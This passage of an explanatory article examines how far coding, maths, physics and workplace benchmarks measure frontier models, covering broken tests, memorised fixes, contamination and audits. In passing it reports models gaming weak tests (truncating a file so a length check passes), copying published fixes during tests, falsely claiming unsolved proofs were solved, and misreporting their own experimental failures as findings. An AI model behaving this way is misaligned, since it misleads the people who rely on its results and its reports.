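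The programmers who wrote these tests were checking one particular fix and had no reason to make the tests accept every other working fix. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the items, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 that seemed sound. This set became SWE-bench Verified, and developers made it a standard part of their model launches. Most of its tasks are small. Epoch AI notes that the reviewers estimated an experienced engineer who knew the code could fix 39% of them in under 15 minutes and another 52% in under an hour.

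### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 scores on Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or to the test. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, it took 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and a further team rechecked any problem they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

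- Narrow tests (35.5%) accept only one way of writing the fix. In one task, the issue asks a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a fix that does the same job under another name fails.
- Wide tests (18.8%) check for things that the task doesn't ask for. One pull request fixed three bugs in a mathematics library at once. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.
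- Other faults made up the remaining 5.1%.

The rate for the whole benchmark is probably much lower than 59.4%, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, and a faulty test is one reason to fail. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, which is 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If they were all impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. Yet Steel.dev, a leaderboard site, lists a score of 93.9% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which must therefore have passed at least 50 or so of them. The model may have worked out the missing details from the surrounding code or remembered the fixes, or the reviewers may have been too strict.

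### What three companies' models remembered

OpenAI looked for memorised fixes with an automated version of the recall prompts described in the previous section. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the human fix and the tests, then allowed it 15 turns to try different ways of getting another model to reproduce them. A judge model graded how much the tested model reproduced, and a second judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed the answer. OpenAI tested its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

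All three models reproduced some code. GPT-5.2 was given a task's number and part of its title, about a login bug in Django, a popular tool for building websites. It wrote the exact fix, including a password check that the title didn't mention. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the number of another Django task and produced the fix with the correct line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in an astronomy library, and quoted a comment and four lines of code from it.

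Gemini's answer is the strongest evidence, since the prompt contained almost nothing to work from. The Claude example is weaker than OpenAI suggests. The human fix in that task was to delete the lines that Claude quoted, so Claude had remembered the old version of the file, which every model can read during the test. OpenAI published only selected examples. It didn't report how many of the 500 fixes each model could reproduce, or how often a model under the same questioning would guess a fix it had never seen.

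### A parameter that the task never named

GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them, django-14725, shows how memory can help a model pass a bad test. Its tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which lets people change existing records through a set of forms but not add new ones. The issue doesn't explicitly ask for that parameter, and a programmer who solved the problem with one called `can_add` would fail the tests.

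GPT-5.2 used the right parameter name, and in its reasoning it wrote, "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add the parameter in version 4.1. OpenAI concluded that the model knew Django's release notes, the public lists of what changed in each version.

This overlap comes from discussion elsewhere on the web, the third kind in the train example. A developer who had removed every copy of SWE-bench from the training data would still have left in the release notes, because a model that knows them is more useful to people who work with Django. GPT-5.2 still had to write working code, but its success is poor evidence that it could fix a bug nobody had fixed before.

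Remembering the human fix helps a model most on tasks like this one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a model can write a working fix for 80% of tasks, and remembering the human fix raises its success rate to 95%. On clearly described tasks, memory adds 15 points. If the tests accept only one of ten equally natural names, the model passes 8% of the time without memory, so memory adds 87 points. If 80 of the 500 tasks are of this second kind, remembering all 80 fixes raises the overall score by about 14 points, compared with 2.4 points for remembering the fixes to 80 clearly described tasks.

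Once the leading models can solve nearly all of the clear tasks, the unclear ones account for most of the differences between them. OpenAI concluded that gains on Verified increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. That is plausible for the last few points, though the audit didn't measure how much of the recent rise came from memorization. OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

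### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

The data company Scale AI built SWE-Bench Pro to replace the older tests, and Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* lists contamination first among the problems the new test was meant to solve. The public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects. The tasks need larger changes than those in Verified, and each issue has a written list of requirements. OpenAI probed models for memorised fixes from Pro and found fewer and milder cases, with no model reproducing a whole fix.

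The best score on the public tasks then rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. On 8 July 2026, OpenAI reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Researchers working with AI agents that could run the code judged 200 of them broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Software engineers, five to each task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Neither group examined the other 445 tasks, so these figures exclude any broken tasks the filter missed.

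Some faults make a task unfairly hard. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for one space but the hidden test expected two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Other prompts left out requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests, however, were too weak and let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review. A model can therefore pass some "broken" tasks, which is how one could score 80.3% on a benchmark with so many of them.

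OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and did not name a replacement. It asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write for the purpose.

OpenAI competes with the other developers whose models it tested, so it is not a neutral auditor. It also had a commercial reason to dislike Pro. On Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, OpenAI's Codex tool with GPT-5.5 scored 31 on Pro, against 64 to 84 on the other tests, as The Decoder reports. When Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE, a newer test, in June, Codex rose from 65 to 76 on the index and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI's withdrawal then came in the same week as its release of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. But the two audits also embarrassed OpenAI, which had created Verified and recommended Pro. Other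 groups, including Scale AI, have since found at least as many faults.

### Scale AI's repairs

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised version from Scale AI and Reflection AI. The two companies repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, so about two-thirds of the benchmark changed. That share is about twice OpenAI's figure, partly because 223 of the repairs affected only the grading files, such as scripts that ran far more tests than needed.

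When the hidden tests checked something that the instructions had left out, the team added it to the instructions, or dropped the task if the addition would have given the solution away. A second engineer, who hadn't seen the original task or its fix, then had to solve the new version from the text alone. In one task, a program had to list the applications installed on a computer. The instructions led models to report "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No system had solved this task in the team's earlier runs, and all five did after the repair.

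On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra 96.9%. Strict tests and faulty grading had evidently caused many of the leading models' remaining failures. But 99.4% may be too high, because the human fixes were online before these models were trained, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out memorisation. One of their two audits also began with the failures of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, which helps to find tests that wrongly fail those models but cannot find tests that wrongly pass them. The team did look for such weak tests in its other audit and dropped 33 tasks because of them.

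### Strict tests and weak tests

Errors in the two directions can partly cancel out. Let *c* be the share of tasks that a model really solves, *r* the share of correct solutions that the tests reject, and *a* the share of wrong solutions that they accept. Then:

score = *c* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*) × *a*

With invented values of *c* = 80%, *r* = 10% and *a* = 50%, the score is 72% + 10% = 82%. That is close to the true 80%, although about one pass in eight is undeserved. A model that really solves 98% of the tasks would score only 89%, so an improvement of 18 points would look like one of seven.

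Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, estimated the effect of overly strict tests. They gave two AI models each task and its tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. On tasks that people had already reviewed, this method caught 89% of those with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in Verified and 35% of those in Pro. The 30 best systems on the Verified leaderboard passed an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

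To check whether these failures were undeserved, they had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the strict parts of the flagged tests. They then reran 2,186 solutions that had failed only on the tests for the fix itself, and 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more solutions pass, so for comparison they also loosened the tests for tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of solutions passed there. If every solution that newly passed on the flagged tasks were correct, the leading systems' scores on Verified would rise by up to 12 points. Some of them are probably wrong, so this is an upper limit.

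The systems that passed flagged tasks must have guessed the missing details, inferred them from the code or remembered them. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models for these details with and without access to the code, and comparing models released at different times. So far nobody seems to have done this on a large scale.

Weak tests raise scores by accepting wrong solutions. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, had language models write plausible but wrong fixes for SWE-bench Verified tasks, and then write new tests to catch them. The new tests rejected about 20% of the solutions that had passed the original ones. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. In one Django task, a database password has to be converted to text before the program passes it on. The original tests tried only passwords that were already text, so 25 solutions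 without the conversion passed.

That example also shows that a new test can itself be too strict. The conversion comes from the human fix, and the issue, at least as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention passwords of any other type. In *TestJack*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem by having an AI agent write tests from the task's instructions. A test counted against a solution only if the human fix passed it, the solution failed it, and a second agent agreed that the instructions required the behaviour. Their method rejected only 7.6% of passing solutions on Verified, though these came from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

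| Audit | Benchmark | Finding | Estimated error in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and Hu | Verified | 23% of tasks have overly strict tests | Up to 12 points too low |
| Yu and colleagues | Verified | 20% of passing solutions are wrong | 15 points too high on average |
| Yao and colleagues | Verified | 7.6% of passing solutions are wrong | 6 points too high |
| Aggarwal and Hu | Pro | 35% of tasks have overly strict tests | Not estimated |
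| Yao and colleagues | Pro | 29.2% of passing solutions are wrong | 15 points too high |
| Yao and colleagues | DeepSWE | 43.5% of passing solutions are wrong | 20 points too high |

On Verified, the two kinds of error are similar in size, so it isn't clear whether its scores are too high or too low overall. All these estimates also depend on the judgement of language models. Yao and colleagues used GPT-5.5 throughout, and when they tried a cheaper version of their audit, the full version confirmed only about half of its rejections.

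Models can also find answers during a test, a separate problem from training overlap that is easier to prevent because the tester controls what the model can reach. Dan and colleagues report that one leading model copied published fixes on 351 of the Pro tasks it solved, and that it still passed only 237 of these after the team blocked access to the fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a setup with no network access and no record of later changes to the code.

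### DeepSWE

The data company Datacurve designed DeepSWE to avoid the faults of reusing old fixes. It had people write the 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects, and never submitted the solutions to those projects. Epoch AI explains that hand-written programs grade each answer by what the code does, regardless of the names or structure the model used. Models have no internet access and attempt every task four times. In a talk for AI Engineer (2026), James Shi of Datacurve pointed out that most of the projects supply only one task, so familiarity with a few projects helps less.

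Datacurve has its own stake in finding flaws in older tests. It audited SWE-bench Pro and found that the graders were wrong on about a third of the attempts it reviewed, according to VentureBeat.

The table shows some of the leading scores on the current version, from LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1*.

| Model | Score | Who ran the test | Listed (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full | 79.0% | Meta, its developer | October |
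| Gemini 4 Argon | 77.9% | Google DeepMind, its developer | October |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 75.5% | Moonshot, its developer | October |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.3% | Anthropic, its developer | November |
| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | Datacurve | September |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.8% | Datacurve | September |

These scores don't establish a ranking, because with 113 tasks the margin of error at a score of 75% is about eight points either way, and the developers didn't all use the same harness. Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash are practically tied here, but Astra solved 46 of the 51 hardest tasks in the repaired Pro, while Flash solved 30.

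Writing the tests by hand hasn't fixed weak grading either. Yao and colleagues rejected a larger share of passing solutions on DeepSWE than on Verified or Pro. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to make a compressed file smaller than another one. It cut off the end of the file, making it unreadable, and passed because the tests compared only the lengths. In another, GPT-5.5's code for replacing parts of a list went wrong when the new values came from the same list, a case the tests didn't cover.

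The solutions in that audit came from older models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so readers can't simply subtract 20 points from the scores in the table. The newest models might make fewer such mistakes. Datacurve has also since published the records of earlier models' attempts, which developers could have included in the newest models' training data.

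## Tests on new and unpublished problems

Testers can also check for memorisation without seeing a model's training data, by giving the model new questions that are as hard as the old ones. If its old score came partly from memory, it should do worse on the new questions. The difficulty is in writing new questions that are equally hard.

The earlier leak formula, with *f* for the leaked fraction and *q* and *p* for success on leaked and clean items, shows why this matters:

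old score − new score = *f* × (*q* − *p*) + *d*

Here *d* is the number of points the model would have lost even without a leak, because the new questions are harder. The tester sees only the total drop, so if a model falls from 80% to 72%, a leak might explain all eight points or none of them. If the new questions are easier, *d* is negative and can hide a leak completely.

The launch tables for GPT-6 Astra show extreme drops on new problems. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models might have read about these vulnerabilities in training, so it built a second set from vulnerabilities dating from June to August 2026. Astra scored 100% on the original set and 39.0% on the new one, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. OpenAI didn't show that the new vulnerabilities are as easy to exploit as the old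 ones, so it is unclear how much of each drop is due to memory.

New questions also can't reveal training on similar tasks, since that helps on old and new items alike.

### New versions of grade-school problems

The most careful attempt to match difficulty is GSM1k, a set of 1,205 word problems that Scale AI commissioned to mirror GSM8K. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) describe its construction in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that took about as many steps, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem for which the two answers differed. The team also removed problems until the answers were about as large as GSM8K's, because models of the time did worse with large numbers.

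They checked the match between the new problems and GSM8K in several ways. Nineteen people tried to pick out the one new problem from a group of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, while guessing would give 20%. Fourteen people solved an average of 4.36 new problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.07 old ones. Two early models whose training data predates GSM8K also scored about the same on both sets, though they were so bad at maths that this is weak evidence.

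The largest drop on the new problems was 8%. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's models did worse on the new set at almost every size. The leading Gemini, GPT and Claude models of early 2024 showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems. Chance can produce a gap of about three points between two sets of this size, so a pattern across a whole family of models is better evidence than a small drop in one model.

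Memorisation seems to explain part of the decline. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K's test questions tended to have larger drops in score on GSM1k, but this relationship accounted for only about a third of the variation between models. Even the models with the largest drops could do some real arithmetic. Phi-2's score dropped by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems.

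Mistral Large, Mistral's strongest model, was the only one in its family whose score did not drop. Zhang and colleagues doubt that Mistral cleaned the training data for just one model. They think a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen the test, so having seen it adds little to the model's score.

GSM-Symbolic, which Apple researchers published in October 2024, produced new problems with less work by turning 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on these than on the originals, and a small model's score could vary by more than ten points between batches. GPT-4o's score barely changed. The researchers then added an irrelevant remark to some problems. In one problem about counting the kiwis a boy picks over three days, the remark was that five were a bit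 smaller than average, and several models subtracted those five. Scores fell by up to 65% on problems of this kind.

This falls short of proving that language models don't reason, although it was widely read as proof. New numbers can make the arithmetic harder, which is *d* in the formula. The irrelevant remark tests whether a model gets distracted, and a model could fail without having memorised anything. Schoolchildren also expect every number in a word problem to matter, and the study had no human comparison group.

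Both studies are now out of date. The top models had already scored above 95% on GSM8K by June 2024, and their successors solve problems that take professional mathematicians days.

### Olympiad proofs, days after the contest

In March 2025, researchers from the MathArena project gave leading models the six problems of the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) soon after the contest. The USAMO requires full proofs, so people with olympiad experience graded the models' answers by hand. In the first round, every model scored below 5% on average, although some of them did very well on contests that require only a numerical answer. The models' responses also typically included a claim that the problem was solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released a few days later, scored about 24%.

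These problems were newer than those in the other contests and also required proofs, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference caused the low scores. Developers had trained these models heavily with rewards for correct final answers, which a model can get by spotting a pattern and guessing the rest. Writing a proof requires a different skill. Many people nevertheless took the result as a sign that the high scores on other contests came from memory.

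The gap closed by July 2025, when experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. These problems were also new, and each model wrote full proofs for five of the six. The result shows that a low score on new problems is a poor guide to what models will fail at a few months later. It doesn't show what was wrong with the March models, because the July models were different and probably used far more compute.

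### Benchmarks that keep changing

Developers can train on a test once it is published, so some benchmarks replace their questions regularly. LiveCodeBench collects programming problems from contest sites and records the date of each, so testers can limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ends. Monthly scores for some of DeepSeek's coding models dropped sharply on problems published after those models were built. LiveBench draws on recent contests, papers and news articles, and covers subjects from maths to language. It marks answers against fixed solutions instead of using another AI model as a judge.

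People have to write or collect most new test questions, which is expensive. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates this work for MMBench, a test of questions about images. Its software determines what kind of image each type of question needs, searches for images uploaded within the past year, and rewrites the search if fewer than seven of the first ten results fit. Language models then write a question, an answer and a step-by-step plan for finding the answer in the image. Other programs carry out the plan, and a model without access to the image has to reach the same answer from their output. The software produced roughly 5,900 questions, and an update takes one or two hours and costs about $30.

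People checked the answers by hand and found that 96% were right. That accuracy is good for $30, but a perfect model could still be marked wrong on up to 4% of the questions, and the scores of many leading models differ by less than that.

Liu and colleagues found weaker signs of memorisation on the new questions, and models ranked similarly on the old and new questions, with a correlation of 0.83. However, they compared only six small open models, and the rankings agreed much less closely for individual types of question. A recent upload date also doesn't guarantee that a picture is new, because people repost old ones.

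LiveCodeBench allows the cleanest comparison of the three because its problems are dated, so a tester can score one model on older and newer problems from the same contests. MMBench-Live does the most to keep questions similar from one version to the next. None of the three can guarantee constant difficulty, so a score may still fall because the newer problems are harder.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access to it

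FrontierMath is a set of original maths problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians and announced in November 2024. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, and only the answer is graded.

Nearly all the problems in FrontierMath are unpublished, so a high score should be hard to explain by memorization. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25.2%, The Decoder reports. Epoch AI had reported scores below 2% for earlier models such as GPT-4, according to Fortune (2025).

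It then came out that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had both the problems and the solutions, apart from a planned set of 50 whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement and got it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have been more open with them. A commenter in the forum thread *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* called the arrangement "an incredibly obvious conflict of interest".

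OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, and one of its researchers said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 "at all". There is no evidence that this is false. But a company can benefit from having the answers without training on them, for example by choosing whichever version of a model or harness scores best. The held-out set didn't exist when OpenAI announced o3's score, so Epoch AI could not independently check the score.

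Epoch AI later ran its own test of o3 and got a different result from OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more compute, and that OpenAI used 180 of the problems while Epoch AI used 290. As with o3's scores on ARC-AGI-1, too many things changed at once to isolate the effect of access.

OpenAI has 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI holds out the other 20, which allow a better test. The table shows how many problems in each group OpenAI's models solved, based on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

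| Model | Problems OpenAI has (28) | Held-out problems (20) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | 3 (11%) | 5 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 (18%) | 10 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 7 (25%) | 11 (55%) |

If OpenAI's access to some of the problems had raised the scores, the models should have done better on those problems than on the ones OpenAI doesn't have. They did worse every time, and Epoch AI concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting".

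That is correct, but less reassuring than it sounds. If the two groups of problems were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would appear by chance only about 3% of the time, so the held-out problems are probably easier. That would make *d* negative, which could hide a benefit from access. A cleaner test would run Claude and Gemini models on the same two groups. If they did better on the held-out problems by a wider margin than OpenAI's models did, this would suggest that access had helped OpenAI.

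On Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI has and 42% of the 53 whose solutions were held out. The gap is in the opposite direction, but with so few held-out problems it could easily be due to chance. OpenAI also has the text of those 53 problems and could have asked mathematicians to solve them, so they are less protected than the held-out part of Tier 4.

Because the problems are secret, few outsiders could check them for mistakes. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, but in May 2026 it announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says that the corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, fixing 135 and removing 12. Some models had therefore lost marks over the previous year and a half because their answers differed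 from incorrect reference answers.

OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI's access can't explain much of that score, because Astra missed only one problem and so must have solved practically all of those still held out. Anthropic has no access to the problems, and its Claude Fable 5 scored 87.8%, or 36 of 41, in the same table. Less than a year earlier, GPT-5 Pro had held the record with 13%.

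Models sometimes solve problems in ways the problems' authors didn't intend. GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work on one Tier 4 problem, and the problem's author didn't know the preprint existed. The combinatorics researcher Jay Pantone noted that models had solved two of his problems with numerical shortcuts he didn't intend. Finding an obscure paper is a useful research skill, but a problem solved through a literature search is weaker evidence of mathematical reasoning than its author would have thought.

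After GPT-5.2 Pro solved a problem written by Joel Hass, who works on the geometry of low-dimensional spaces, he suggested a harder formulation, and the model solved that too. Inventing a variation on the spot gives a problem's author much of the value of a new benchmark from a single question.

### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

The clearest recent test of this kind comes from theoretical physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked specialists for problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to guess and not public. They collected 50, on subjects from fluid flow to black holes. A world expert on a problem's topic would typically need a day or less to solve it, and physicists in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

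Most of the problems are variations on published work. One is based on a paper about black holes in a five-dimensional spacetime and requires a similar calculation in four dimensions. The solver has to find or remember the paper, adapt its equations, and write a program that solves them numerically without breaking down at the end points. One of the paper's authors took about a day to solve the problem.

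Chandra and colleagues ran five models in ordinary coding tools, once with web search and once without. They gave no hints and marked only the final answers.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

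Astra's run with web search cost about $2.30 per problem. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few problems mean little. The one problem that no model solved is to find an equation that produces a given curve, and the solution depends partly on a play on the wording.

At first Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. When the specialists checked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and Astra's answers were right. This is unusually good evidence against memorisation, because a model that had learned the answer key would have repeated its errors.

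Chandra and colleagues can't entirely rule out a leak, because some contributors had used AI tools while working on their problems. Such a leak would have had to pass through a company's servers into a model's training data, and it would have supplied the wrong answers to the problems with faulty solutions.

Several of the physics problems need detailed formulas from particular papers, which a person would have to look up, yet the models did almost as well without the web. Chandra and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised large parts of the research literature. That is different from remembering the answers to the problems, and human experts depend on the same kind of knowledge.

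The weaker models made errors by remembering a formula without adapting it. On the black-hole problem, Gemini and GLM used the published formulas for five dimensions, which are wrong in four. Even Opus 5.5 once took its starting data from a relevant paper instead of using the data given in the question. It made this mistake only when it could search the web.

Progress in this field has been fast. In February 2025, *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested the models of the day on 57 new problems and found that the research-level ones were mostly unsolved. Chandra and colleagues used a different set of problems, so the scores can't be compared directly, but they think their problems are harder on average than those in other collections.

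A correct final answer doesn't show that the argument behind it is sound. *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, has 63 problems that require deriving a published result and 43 that require working out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. *PHYRD* reports that the remaining failures involve missing arguments and theoretical structure as well as algebra. Grading only a final number could easily miss these failures. The benchmark's makers plan to add dated problems from new research.

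Chandra and colleagues are also cautious in interpreting their result, because a calculation with a checkable answer comes late in a physicist's work, after somebody has chosen a theory, asked a good question about it and turned the question into something calculable. In their experience, current models are bad at dropping a problem that proves too hard and finding an easier one that is just as interesting. When asked to suggest new problems, the models dwell on details that a physicist would find dull. Chandra and colleagues say that these are impressions they haven't measured.

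### Problems that nobody had solved

A model cannot memorise the answer to an open problem, because no answer exists yet. When GPT-5.4 Pro launched, Epoch AI tested it on a separate collection of unsolved maths problems, and it solved none. Later in 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous problems in mathematics. Chandra and colleagues mention the Navier–Stokes problem and a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the study of how connected paths form in random networks. According to OpenAI, Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The previous record was 240.

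Two more results followed in November, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed them on his blog. Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP. The question, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, is whether certain formulas that are easy to write down need an enormous number of additions and multiplications to evaluate. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much a quantum computer can gain on problems whose input has no special structure. A computer has checked the proofs of both results.

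These results refute the view that frontier models only recall what they have read. Many of the proofs probably recombine known techniques, but so do most proofs by human mathematicians, and no one had found the right combinations for these problems in decades of trying.

Solutions to new mathematics problems are much weaker evidence of general intelligence than of mathematical ability, partly because mathematics is unusually easy to check. A system can try thousands of approaches and use a proof checker to discard the failures. If each attempt is independent and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^3000, or about 95%. One valid proof of a famous theorem is a major achievement however many attempts failed. A lawyer or nurse who succeeded once in 1,000 attempts would be useless, and no checker could pick out the good attempt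 in advance.

The public also sees a selected sample, because companies announce the problems their systems solve and seldom list the ones they fail to solve. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a success rate. Epoch AI's report of zero solutions for GPT-5.4 Pro is more informative than it looks, because Epoch AI specified in advance which problems counted. A similar count for a current model, on a list of open problems fixed beforehand, would be much better evidence of its range than a proof of another famous theorem.

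The results also came from different systems. Physical Superintelligence used an unreleased Anthropic model inside its own research software. The AGI Society notes that the Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal OpenAI model, not from Astra. The proofs therefore can't be combined as evidence that any one model has broad abilities.

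## Work and everyday tasks that benchmarks leave out

Benchmark makers need tasks that every model can attempt under the same conditions and that somebody can afford to grade, so they mostly pick short ones with complete instructions and a recognisable right answer. Few jobs have anything like the proof checker that can confirm a theorem. An accountant adds up ledgers, which a tester could easily turn into benchmark questions, but she also has to find out from an embarrassed client why the ledger doesn't add up, and nobody has a cheap way to test that.

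Suppose testers can turn a fraction *b* of a job into benchmark items, and a model does a share *s* of that part well and a share *u* of the rest. Then:

share of the job done well = *b* × *s* + (1 − *b*) × *u*

If *b* is 40% and the model scores 95% on the benchmark, it does between 38% and 98% of the job well. Where it falls in that range depends on *u*, which the benchmark doesn't measure.

Benchmarks made from paid work have the same problem in a milder form. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three of them, including OpenAI's GDPval. They expected higher scores to reflect real usefulness, but thought the tasks were too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could take over a whole profession. Coding benchmarks also leave out part of the work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that bug reports and fixes in open-source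 projects often come out of long exchanges between maintainers and contributors. The benchmarks include the reports and fixes, but the model being tested takes no part in those exchanges.

### Epoch AI tries to automate itself

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes a simple alternative, which is to pick tasks that people regularly do at work and check every so often how well AI does them. The researcher Anson Ho tried this with his own job in February 2026, and the AI failed every task.

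*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. According to Epoch AI, each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would have, and one attempt without human help. Graders checked the results against a list of what Epoch AI would expect from its staff.

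Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the listed requirements on average. Epoch AI would hand a task over to AI only at 100%, and would have rejected or sent back all of this work if an employee had submitted it.

Some of the mistakes were serious. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, Astra set the output limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 designed a crowded, hard-to-read chart despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style, while a human designer made a clean and simple one.

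Epoch AI repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their scores on Epoch AI's benchmark index are roughly equal. Two Claude models reached contractor level at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

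A 17-point gap between two models with nearly equal index scores is a good reason not to read the index as a measure of usefulness at work. The gap may arise partly because an overall score hides differences between subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that in September Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. The work study also has only 11 tasks, so a 50-point difference on just four of them would produce a gap of about 18 points.

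Epoch AI removes tasks once AI can do them, so the list is by design limited to tasks that models can't yet do. The finding that no model met the standard on any task therefore makes models look less capable than they are. For example, Epoch AI had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step.

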